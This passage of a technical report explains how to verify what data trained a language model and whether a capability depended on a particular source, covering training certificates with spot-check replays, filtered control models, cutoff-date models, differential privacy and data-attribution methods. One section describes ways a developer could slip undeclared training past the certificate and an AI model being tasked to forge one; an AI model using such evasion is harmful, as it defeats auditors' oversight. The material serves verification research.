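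Storing all the weights after every update would be far too slow, so Liu and Sharma use a *sketch*. The system multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, which turns a row of, say, 2,000 numbers into 20. It then hashes the results. Some changes to a row leave the 20 numbers the same, but Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter at least 21 of the 2,000 weights. Anyone who receives the finished model can compute its sketch and look for it in the certificate.

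Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When they secretly added, removed or replaced training sequences, the system caught the changes about as often as the theory predicts. They also tried to change a model's outputs while leaving its sketch intact, and the sketch detected every attempt that they report. On the largest model, split across two processors, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, and a frontier run uses vastly more tokens and far more chips.

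The certificate also allows exact searches. The system hashes every run of *L* consecutive tokens in the training data, where *L* is a fixed number. The owner of a source can hash it the same way and look for matches. Liu and Sharma's public website stores the hashes in a compact form that sometimes reports false matches but never misses a real one. If the search finds nothing, no run of *L* tokens from the source was in the declared data. An exact copy of that length could then have entered training only through undeclared updates, which the replays are meant to detect.

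All of this depends on the *attestor*, the program that makes the random draws and signs the records. The replays run on the developer's machines, and the checker later examines only the certificate. In the fast version of the system, the attestor is deliberately scrambled software, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot imitate it, extract its code or alter it without invalidating the certificate. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, to produce a valid certificate for a model with undeclared training data, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. That is weak evidence about what a company could do with stronger models, more time and full control of the machines. A zero-knowledge attestor would avoid the assumption about scrambled software but run more slowly.

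The system also assumes that the checker has the starting weights and that these do not already contain undeclared training. This is easy to arrange for a run that starts from random numbers, but not for one that fine-tunes somebody else's model. The system also has to limit the size of the training program, since the program could itself contain text. Finally, an abandoned run has to count as a failure. A developer with 250 undeclared updates would pass a check of 1% of updates about 8% of the time, so if it could discard failed runs, it would need about 12 attempts on average to pass.

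The worst-case guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is also much weaker than the spot-check formula. Suppose someone alters only 21 of a model's 100 million weights, in a way that the sketch misses. A replay would catch the change only if it happened to compare one of those 21, so the proven chance of catching it is about two in a billion. This probably matters less for undeclared data. With a common optimizer such as AdamW, an extra document changes the running averages as well as the weights, and a replay compares those averages in full, so the ordinary formula should apply.

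The developer's disclosures determine what a checker can verify. If the developer releases the weights, training data and training procedure, the checker can confirm what the data did and did not include. If it releases the weights but keeps the training data private, a certificate can still show that a given set of test questions was not used in training. The owner of a restricted source could presumably supply that source in place of the test questions. A developer that only sells access to its model cannot offer the public either check and would have to give the weights to an auditor.

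### Searching the record

Even a perfect record shows only which files the developer used. A spot check can expose a developer that hid some of its data. But if a developer accidentally collected a restricted source in a web crawl and recorded it faithfully, every replay would succeed, and nobody would know the source was there until someone searched for it.

An exact search is simple, but its result depends on how many consecutive tokens must match. If a copy differs from the original in every twentieth token, a search for runs of 10 tokens will find it and a search for runs of 50 will not. Very short runs produce many coincidental matches, because unrelated documents share stock phrases. An exact search may miss the same text in another file format. It may also miss near-duplicates like those that let Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' models complete deleted passages. It misses paraphrases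 and text that another model wrote after training on the source.

People can search a fully open corpus for their own work without asking the developer. The developers of OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia publish their training data along with the weights, which is how Nik Khah could count copies of sentences from novels. For most open models, the public still has to trust that the published data is what the developer trained on. Donaghy and colleagues removed much of that uncertainty for OPEN-1B by letting outsiders re-run its pretraining steps on the published data and check whether the results match exactly.

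When both the corpus and the source are private, neither side may want to show its files to the other. Comparing hashes lets the source's owner look for matches without reading the corpus. But if the hashes are public, anyone who can guess a passage can test whether it was in the data. A developer whose training data includes private messages may therefore need an auditor to run the search instead.

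Suppose Anthropic had kept a record like this for every stage of training the model that found the ART enzymes, and had let an auditor search it for Mestre's drafts. If the auditor found no match, Mestre could be fairly confident that the declared data contained no long passage of his text. The data could still contain a restatement of his findings, and the agents' instructions, which no training record covers, could still contain his ideas. If Anthropic did not keep such a record at the time, it cannot reconstruct one from the finished weights.

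## Would the model have the capability without the source?

A training record can show which documents a developer used, but not whether a particular capability depends on them. The most direct way to find out is to train a control model without the restricted source and test whether it still has the capability. Researchers have mostly run such experiments to learn whether filtering the data would keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but the same design could settle a dispute about where a capability came from.

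### Designing the comparison

If a developer makes a control by deleting 8% of the training documents and changing nothing else, the control also trains on less text and may do worse for that reason alone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by training its filtered models on the remaining documents slightly more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, drew on a larger pool of documents to keep the number of examples equal. That avoids repetition, but the extra documents might themselves teach the capability.

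Training results also vary by chance, so one control is rarely enough. Suppose a model's test score varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The gap between one original and one control then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points even if the source makes no difference, so a 3-point gap is weak evidence that the source mattered. With five originals and five controls, the standard deviation of the gap between the averages falls to about 1.3 points, and a 3-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

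The developer should choose the capability test before training the control. Otherwise it could try several tests and report the one on which the control does best. It should also say in advance how small a gap would count as no real difference, because a small, noisy test will rarely show a significant gap even if one exists. Suppose the original model and the control in the enzyme dispute each found ART in 80 of 100 searches. Their true rates could still easily differ by 9 points. With 400 searches each, that margin would shrink to about 5 points.

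A test can also mislead if a model can score well without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to biological weapons, and found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. A control that had learned this trick would seem to have the knowledge. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, leaving 868 questions. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

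Someone has to check how much the filter missed. One way is to plant 1,000 copies, translations and paraphrases of the source in the data before filtering, then count how many remain. If 10 remain, the filter misses about 1%, and a dataset that held 50,000 such documents would still hold about 500 after filtering.

The planted documents have to resemble the real ones. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers for hazardous text on synthetic documents generated by a language model for the purpose. The best got an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But when they added this classifier to their filter as a second step, the resulting model had slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained with no filter at all. They suspect that real web documents looked too different from the synthetic ones.

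### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their strict filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list of specialist biology words. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they showed no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects. The original model's knowledge therefore seems to have depended on something in the removed documents.

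A low score can also mean that a model has the knowledge but doesn't show it. The researchers checked for this by training the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text. Some models had learned the biology and then gone through a procedure meant to suppress it, and their scores quickly recovered. The encyclopedia text can't have taught them much about biological threats, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights. The filtered models did not improve, which is good evidence that they lacked the knowledge.

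Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Slow relearning is useful evidence that the models had not already picked up most of the skill from other documents, because a model that had would presumably need only a little more training to acquire the rest.

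The experiment is less informative about any single source. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much, so the discarded documents included plenty of harmless biology. If the owner of one paper claimed that the model had learned a fact from it, the right control would be a model trained on everything except that paper. That model might well reproduce the fact, since other papers probably mention it.

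The filtered models also did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, so they could use the missing knowledge when it was provided. A control therefore needs the same access to files and search results as the original model, and neither should be able to look up the source during the test.

Chen and colleagues got a much smaller effect. Their filter targeted material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or a third. The other two thirds might come from hazardous documents that the filter missed, from ordinary chemistry and biology, or from tricks like picking the longest answer. The score alone isn't enough to tell these apart.

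### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a similar comparison on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise as its later training grew, and traced the rise to security material in the data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is scored on success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot did not want an open release to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

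The company's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

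These four percentages match 19, 17, 7 and 18 successes out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If it had 21, the released model solved two fewer than the version without the cuts. Even if those were the only two tasks on which the versions differed, luck alone would make both favor the version without the cuts a quarter of the time, so the comparison would be weak evidence that removing the data had any effect. The jump from K3's 7 tasks to 17 is far too large to be luck.

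Suppose, though, that a larger test confirmed the percentages. The version without cuts gained 57.2 points over K3, and the released model gained 47.7, or 83% as much. So most of the improvement did not need the removed material. It's tempting to conclude that the remaining 81% does not derive from cyberattack data at all, but there are several other explanations:

- The released model started from K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so it would have kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its own pretraining. More practice at coding could have made that older knowledge more useful.
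- The filter may have missed some material. Ordinary programming data is full of bug reports and fixes, and many of these describe a security flaw without calling it one.
- The general coding tasks and the security tasks may each have been enough to teach the same skills. The version without cuts could then have learned a skill from the security tasks, even though the released model learned it elsewhere.

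General skill may well explain most of the score. Writing an exploit mainly requires reading code closely and working out why a program doesn't work as intended, and a coding model does both constantly in training.

Further controls could separate these explanations. Testing for inherited knowledge would require Moonshot to filter K3's original pretraining data and retrain from random weights. Moonshot could also test whether either kind of task is enough by training a version with the security tasks but few of the general coding ones. If that version scored 75%, for example, the 9.5-point gap would greatly understate how much a model can learn from the security tasks.

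### What smaller controls can show

Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that such experiments are rare in public research because they take so much money and time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that rule, each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, took roughly 1,600 times as many. Training with five seeds would take five times as much compute as training with one, and each new complainant would need a new set of controls.

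A developer can avoid most of this cost if it added the source only in the last stage of training. It can then create the control by repeating only that stage without the source. Banaei and colleagues saved money this way when they re-ran the final 50 billion tokens of OLMo's pretraining. But the developer then needs a training record to show that the source was absent from the earlier stages.

Otherwise, the developer can train a smaller control model without Mestre's drafts. If it finds ART, that would be strong evidence that the large model didn't need the drafts either, since a larger model trained on the same data can usually do what a smaller one can. Failure would be much weaker evidence that the large model needed them, because it might work out what the small one could not.

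Whether a larger model could do without the source depends on the capability. No model, however large, can deduce the nickname "jumbotrons" from a DNA sequence. But a larger model might well learn to notice unusual repeats without any document about them. Training pairs of models, one with the source and one without, at several sizes would help show how the source's effect changes with size. If removing the source lowered the score by 30 points at 1 billion parameters, 20 at 3 billion and 10 at 10 billion, we would expect the source to matter little for a frontier model, though such trends can break.

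This might be part of why O'Brien and colleagues' models scored at chance after filtering while Moonshot's model kept most of its score, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training and tested with WMDP-Bio, which mostly asks for facts, while Moonshot tested a practical skill. Data attribution methods try to estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing a source, but researchers still need some retrained models to check the estimates.

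### Models trained only on older text

A cutoff date is a crude but thorough way to exclude a source. If Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, text written before 2022 cannot contain his drafts, a paraphrase of them, a colleague's slides about them, or a training task that someone designed after reading them. The developer can exclude all of these without having to find them.

The drawback is that the control also lacks everything else written since. If the control still has the capability, that is good evidence that the source was unnecessary. If it doesn't, the reason could be the absence of the source or of any other later text.

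*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model pretrained on text from before that year. One proposed use for such models is an "Einstein test" of whether a model can arrive at a later scientific theory by itself. A few documents about the theory leaking into the training data would invalidate the test.

The researchers found a leak. They had filtered their largest collection by each publication's primary date, so a journal founded in 1890 could pass the filter along with its volumes from the 1920s. They also warn that their tests may miss other leaks, such as social values from after 1913. Asking a model about later events is fairly easy, but to detect later values, someone has to draw out particular answers and judge them.

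The researchers also had trouble measuring what the model could do. They cut a modern benchmark down to 5,362 questions about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and then tried rewriting the questions. The style of the language strongly affected the scores. A control model trained on old text could therefore fail a test because the wording is unfamiliar, which would make the capability seem to depend on newer text when it doesn't.

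Asking a current model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is no substitute for using a model trained only on earlier data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) recounts that Lopez-Lira and colleagues found models recall past economic figures even when told to respect an earlier boundary. Other researchers have found that a model's effective cutoff often differs from the one its developer reports, so the cutoff needs to be tested too. When Gao and colleagues gave a model only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, the chance of any answer other than "unknown" dropped sharply for dates after the model's cutoff. If a supposedly date-limited model kept answering for dates past its cutoff, that would suggest later data had leaked into its training, though the model might also be guessing.

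Membership inference is not much help with such leaks. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), which concerns forecasts of events that have already happened, points out that a model can know an outcome without having trained on the question, because the outcome may appear in thousands of other documents. Researchers can look for a drop in accuracy on events after the cutoff, but a drop can occur without a leak, since anyone forecasts better with more recent information. The lack of a drop doesn't rule out a leak either. In another 2026 study, accuracy didn't drop on questions that language models had written or reworded, even though the models had been exposed to the material.

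### Near access-freeness

Some training methods put a mathematical limit on how much a source can affect the model, compared with a model trained without it. Nobody has to train that second model to know that the limit holds.

Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed one such limit for copyright in 2023, called *near access-freeness*. For each copyrighted work, they imagine a "safe" model that had no access to it. The real model satisfies the definition if, for every prompt,

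probability that the real model copies the work ≤ 2^*k* × probability that the safe model does

A smaller *k* sets a stricter limit. At *k* = 10 the factor is 1,024, so if the safe model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing something very similar to the work, the real model's chance would be at most about one in a billion.

They also gave a way to build such a model:

1. The developer splits the data into two halves, with no work in both.
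2. It trains one model on each half.
3. For each possible output, it takes the lower of the two models' probabilities.
4. It scales these up so that they add to 1.

A model that has memorized a song might give it a probability of 40%, while the other model, which never trained on the song, might give it one in a trillion. The combined model uses the lower probability for each output, then scales these probabilities so they add up to 1. If they add up to 0.5 before scaling, each one doubles, and the song ends up with a probability of two in a trillion.

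*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that this construction can still allow verbatim copying. Copyright protects a work's wording but not its ideas, so Cohen imagines a training method that stores each work in a lookup table under a summary of its ideas. When a user enters the summary, the model trained on the half of the data containing the work gives the work a probability of 100% and every other output a probability of zero. The other model gives the work a tiny probability. The lower of the two probabilities is zero for every output except the work, so when the developer scales the probabilities to add up to 1, the work's probability becomes 100%. The combined model therefore recites the work to a user who knew only its ideas.

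This doesn't contradict the original theorem, because the limit the construction guarantees depends on the prompt. When the two models' outputs differ almost completely, as they do here, *k* is too large to rule anything out.

Cohen's other proof covers models that keep *k* small for every prompt. Such a model can still leak a little information with each answer, and a user can ask many times. For example, if the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, a real model with *k* = 0.1 may give one of the two answers up to 53.6% of the time. If it gives the true value of some bit of a book that often, a user who asks 5,000 times and takes the majority answer will almost certainly get that bit right. Repeating this for every bit recovers the whole book.

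These models are deliberately perverse, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may protect works well enough in ordinary use. But a developer could not offer it as proof that its model will not copy. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann also object on legal grounds, because someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

### Cohen's clean-room definition

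Cohen's alternative borrows from the clean rooms that software companies use. It considers the user and the model together, since a user can make almost any model copy by asking it to repeat a text. The definition involves two probabilities:

- β is the highest chance that the user, working with a model trained without a certain work and everything that stems from it, would still produce something substantially similar to a work missing from that model's data.
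- κ is the highest chance that the same user, working with the real model, produces something substantially similar to any copyrighted work.

A training method is *(κ, β)-clean* if every user whose risk of copying is at most β in the imaginary clean room has a risk of at most κ in reality. Someone who would be very unlikely to copy a work if the model had not been trained on it is then also unlikely to copy it when the model has been. The lookup-table model fails this test because a user who knows only the ideas behind a work would rarely produce its wording in the clean room but always gets it from the real model.

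The definition makes the right comparison, but nobody can check whether a particular user meets the condition. Cohen concedes that even the user can't, and guesses that a conscientious person could keep β to around one in a million or one in a billion.

### Differential privacy

Cohen proves that a training method meets this definition if it has *differential privacy* and the dataset contains no duplicates in the copyright sense. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the probability of any result. If two datasets differ by a single record, then for every possible result,

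probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. Here e is about 2.718, a smaller ε means a stricter limit, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this by capping how far each record can move the weights and adding random noise to every update.

At ε = 1, and ignoring δ, adding or removing one record can change a probability by a factor of at most 2.7. Suppose the model that ran the enzyme search had been trained this way, that Mestre's drafts formed one record, and that the model found ART in 80% of searches. It failed in 20%, so without the drafts it would have failed in at most about 54% (2.7 × 20%) and found ART in at least 46%. This limits how much of the model's success could have come from the drafts, even if they were in the training data.

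The limit weakens quickly when the same material appears more than once. Removing ten near-copies means removing ten records, each of which can change the probability by a factor of 2.7, for a combined factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Something that would happen one time in a million without the source could happen about 2% of the time with it. If Mestre's drafts had been spread over ten conversations, and each counted as a record, the guarantee would provide almost no evidence about ART.

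This is why Cohen requires what he calls a *golden* dataset, in which at most one item stems from any copyrighted work. Such a dataset could contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. For a golden dataset that draws on *N* copyrighted works, the theorem gives

κ = (e^ε × *N* + 1) × β + *N* × δ

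With ε = 1, δ = 0, *N* = 10,000 works and a β of one in a billion, κ is about one in 37,000. The risk grows with *N* because the proof adds up the risks for each work. Cohen thinks this is too pessimistic, since someone drawing a realistic bird is in no danger of reproducing the Cat in the Hat.

Building a golden dataset takes legal judgment as well as software, because two items can share protected material without sharing exact wording. Cohen considers it feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and "hopeless" for pretraining a large model. A developer could more realistically use this method for fine-tuning, but the guarantee would not cover anything the model had already learned in pretraining.

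Differential privacy also makes it harder to find out what was in the data. At ε = 1 and δ = 0 (no exceptions to the guarantee), no test of the finished model can give a likelihood ratio above 2.7 or below 1/2.7 for whether any one record was used. If someone starts out 50% sure that a developer used a document, even the best possible test would leave them between 27% and 73% sure. The developer would need a verifiable log of the training run to show that it excluded the document, or even that it added the noise differential privacy requires.

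## Can data attribution trace a capability to its sources?

*Data attribution* methods estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a model's behavior, without training a new control model for every complaint. The best methods are very accurate for fine-tuning but have done poorly in published tests on whole pretraining runs. A low attribution score for a restricted source is weak evidence that a capability did not come from it. High scores for permitted data can help a developer more, if retraining confirms them.

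### What the methods estimate

Give every training document a weight, which is 1 if the developer trained on it normally and 0 if the developer left it out. The model's behavior is then a function *f* of all these weights. For a set of documents *D*, attribution methods try to estimate

effect of leaving out *D* = *f*(everything except *D*) − *f*(everything)

When *D* is a single document, the difference between the control model and the original is called leave-one-out influence, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) traces to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg in 1982. Measuring it directly for each of a billion documents would take a billion and one training runs, including the original.

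Most attribution methods need the behavior to be expressed as a number that changes smoothly with the model's weights, such as the log-probability of an answer. An agent's 21-hour search for enzymes doesn't fit that description. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround in which another model scores several attempts at a task. The method then looks for training data that made the high-scoring attempts more likely. In principle, Anthropic could use this to look for the documents that made Claude more likely to flag the ART repeats.

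### Deriving the influence function

An *influence function* estimates the effect of a document without retraining. Frank Hampel developed the idea for statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to modern machine learning in 2017. The usual derivation assumes that training has found the weights that minimize total loss.

1. At the lowest point, the gradient of the total loss is zero. (A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes.) The documents pull the weights in different directions, and the pulls cancel out.
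2. Removing document *d* removes its pull. The weights then move in a direction that makes *d* harder to predict, which is given by the gradient of the loss on *d*.
3. The curvature of the total loss determines how far they move. If the loss rises steeply in some direction, the other documents hold the weights in place. If it is nearly flat, the weights move a long way. Multiplying by the inverse of the curvature accounts for this.
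4. The gradient of the behavior converts the movement of the weights into a change in the behavior.

Together these steps give

effect of leaving out *d* ≈ (gradient of the behavior) × (inverse curvature) × (gradient of the loss on *d*)

For example, suppose a model has one weight and must predict the numbers 2, 4 and 9, with a loss of half the squared error on each. Training sets the weight to their average, 5. The gradient of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the total curvature is 3, with each number contributing 1. The formula predicts that leaving out the 9 would lower the weight by 4/3, to about 3.7. The weight would actually fall to 3, the average of 2 and 4. The formula underestimates the change because removing a third of the data also changes the curvature. With 1,000 numbers, it would underestimate the change by only 0.1%.

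Language models fit these assumptions badly. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, and a model with a billion weights has a curvature matrix with 10^18 entries. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues made the calculation feasible for large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backward through the actual training run, update by update, to calculate how a tiny change in each document's weight would have changed the final behavior. This requires neither a lowest point nor the curvature matrix. The calculation is exact for tiny changes, but estimating the effect of removing a document altogether still means extrapolating along a straight line. Tracing each behavior takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The method also works only if the behavior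 varies smoothly with the data weights, and many standard training setups have to be modified to achieve that.

### How well the predictions match retraining

Researchers usually test these methods with the *linear datamodeling score*. They retrain a model on many random subsets of the data, measure its behavior each time, and compare the results with the method's predictions. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and measured behavior, so 1 means the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

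Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on the same 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. Two papers studied models trained from scratch. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) used small models that learned arithmetic alongside web text, and *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) used models with up to 1.38 billion parameters.

| Method | Model and training | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
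| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | GPT-2, fine-tuning | 0.98 | Quirke and colleagues |
| SOURCE | GPT-2, fine-tuning | 0.39 | Quirke and colleagues |
| EK-FAC | GPT-2, fine-tuning | 0.26 | Quirke and colleagues |
| TrackStar | GPT-2, fine-tuning | 0.18 | Quirke and colleagues |
| MAGIC | 152 million parameters, 100 updates at a time | 0.86–0.99 | Lee and colleagues |
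| MAGIC | 86 million parameters, full run from scratch | 0.17–0.22 | Lee and colleagues |
| STRIDE | 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, pretraining | 0.16–0.18 | Dagli and colleagues |
| LoGra | 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, pretraining | 0.11–0.13 | Dagli and colleagues |

A correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ranks. MAGIC fails on full runs because the quantity it carries backward grows too large. In Lee and colleagues' 86-million-parameter model, that quantity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per update, which compounds to a factor of more than 10^50 over 30,518 updates, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the growth made the scores finite, but they barely predicted the effect of retraining.

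Even the high scores come from tests that removed documents at random. Ilyas and Engstrom predicted the effect of removing 1% of the data almost perfectly, but their predictions got worse as they removed more. Finding the effect of one author's work requires removing a set of closely related documents, which is a harder case.

In a more targeted test, Quirke and colleagues took one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained without hazardous biology, with about 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly of relevant biology. They then used MAGIC to rank the tokens by how much they helped the model on biology questions. Retraining without the top 10% raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is good evidence that MAGIC found text that mattered, though again only for fine-tuning.

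Retraining models to validate attributions takes a lot of compute, about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar. For models too large to retrain, *LoRIF* (2026) recommends the "tail-patch" test, which trains the finished model a little more on the top-ranked documents and measures how much the behavior strengthens. But a document could pass that test without having been in the training data, so passing is only weak evidence of where the capability came from.

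Random seeds also complicate the comparison. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured the ratio of the variance in behavior due to the seed to the variance due to the choice of data. It was 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuning. With one retraining per subset, a method that perfectly predicted average behavior would score about 1/√(1 + ratio), which is 0.48 for the classifier and 0.85 for GPT-2. Seed noise can therefore make a good method look mediocre, but it probably doesn't explain a score of 0.26 on GPT-2.

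MAGIC avoids this noise by fixing the seed, so its predictions apply to one particular training run. That suits a dispute about a model that a developer has already released. However, when Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the rankings of individual 512-token blocks barely correlated with the original ones (at most 0.09), so which document gets the credit depends partly on the seed. The patterns for broad categories of data, such as worked examples, did carry over.

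### Matching the output to training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for pieces of a model's output. Starting at each word in the output, it finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of Celine Dion, in which one match is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

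A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model would have written something else without them. The tool can also miss a real source whose wording has changed. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a program broke long matches into short fragments that many files share, and the true source often no longer ranked first.

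Dagli and colleagues showed that similarity does not always indicate influence. They planted copies of math test problems in a fine-tuning set and searched for them with AirRep, a similarity-based method. AirRep found 89.8% of the copies that the model had memorized and 94.2% of those it hadn't, so it was evidently detecting identical text rather than the effect of training on it. In music, *Computational Copyright* (2023) found that three measures of how alike two pieces sound had almost no correlation with the effects of retraining.

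A document can also influence an answer without containing it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier work in which the most influential passages often didn't state the fact in question, though this was less common in larger models.

Text search is still the better tool for some jobs. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts that it could have learned only from the documents stating them. An ordinary keyword search found those documents reliably, while most influence methods did badly. To check whether his drafts were in a dataset, Mario Rodríguez Mestre would do better to start by searching for "jumbotrons" than by calculating influence.

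### Does a low score mean that the source made no difference?

Suppose a model finds ART in 80 of 100 searches, but would find ART in only 3 if it had trained on neither Mestre's drafts nor a certain set of permitted papers. There are four simple possibilities.

| What could teach the skill | Trained on both | Without the drafts | Without the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the papers | 80 | 80 | 3 |
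| Only the drafts | 80 | 3 | 80 |
| Either one alone | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Only the two together | 80 | 3 | 3 |

If either source alone is enough to produce the capability, both get a leave-one-out score of zero, even if the model learned from both and would lose 77 successes if both were removed.

Having more than one sufficient source for an output could matter in court. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes judging an output by whether the model could still produce it if trained without the claimant's work. That test would clear the developer whenever another source was enough to produce the output, even if the model had learned from the claimant's work. Such cases may be common, because *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that copies and derivative works may remain in the data after the developer removes the original. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*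 (2024) reports generated samples that no single source accounts for. The experiment removed only one source at a time, so some of those samples might have had several sources that were each sufficient.

The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides credit differently. It averages how much each source adds over every order in which the sources could be added. Whichever of the papers and the drafts comes first adds 77 successes and the other adds none, so each gets 38.5. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) works out the general case, in which leave-one-out gives every redundant example zero credit and the Shapley value divides the credit equally.

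Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a model for every combination of sources, which is more than a million models for 20 sources. The Shapley value also measures what a model could have learned from each source rather than what it did learn. If the model had mastered the skill from the papers before it reached the drafts, the drafts would still get half the credit. A developer with saved checkpoints could directly examine what the model learned from the drafts by running MAGIC over the 100 updates around the point where the drafts entered training.

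Influence scores can be low even for the only documents that taught a model something. In the standard calculation, the gradient for each token is multiplied by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. At *p* = 0.99, only 1% of the gradient is left, so a document's score can shrink because the model has learned it well. Yu and colleagues increased the number of documents stating each invented fact from 1 to 50. The method from *TRAK* (2023) could find about 90% of those documents at first but under 10% by the end, although they were the only source of the fact.

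Yu and colleagues fixed much of this by dropping the 1 − *p* factor and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised one simple method's success in one test from 1% to 100%. A developer who had used the standard version could have reported in good faith that the documents that taught the model the fact had little influence.

Positive and negative scores can also cancel. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, worked examples were heavily overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks, and their average score was near zero. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Some of that drop may have occurred because the test problems were laid out like the worked examples, but the near-zero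 average still didn't mean that the model didn't need them.

Documents that each have a small effect can have a large effect together. If 1,000 documents each add 0.05 percentage points to a success rate, together they add 50 points. But if the rate has a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, reliably detecting the effect of one such document would take about 25,000 models trained with it and 25,000 without. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) detected the effects of single examples in a small network, but only by training a very large number of copies. Testing the whole collection at once makes more sense.

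Adding up individual scores is a poor substitute for that test. In the table, the joint effect is 77 in both cases, but the two scores add up to 0 when either source is enough and to 154 when both are necessary. On one task with twelve groups of data, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that predictions that let the groups interact had a correlation of 0.164 with retraining results, compared with 0.031 for sums of individual scores.

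*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a way to predict the effect of removing a whole set of training data, such as all of one artist's work. It approximates the model's behavior with a polynomial in the data weights, whose higher terms capture interactions between documents that a straight line would miss. Because storing a number for every pair of documents would be impossible for a large dataset, the method repeats the training calculation with small random changes to all the data weights and keeps compact summaries. It can later use these summaries to estimate the effect of deleting any chosen set.

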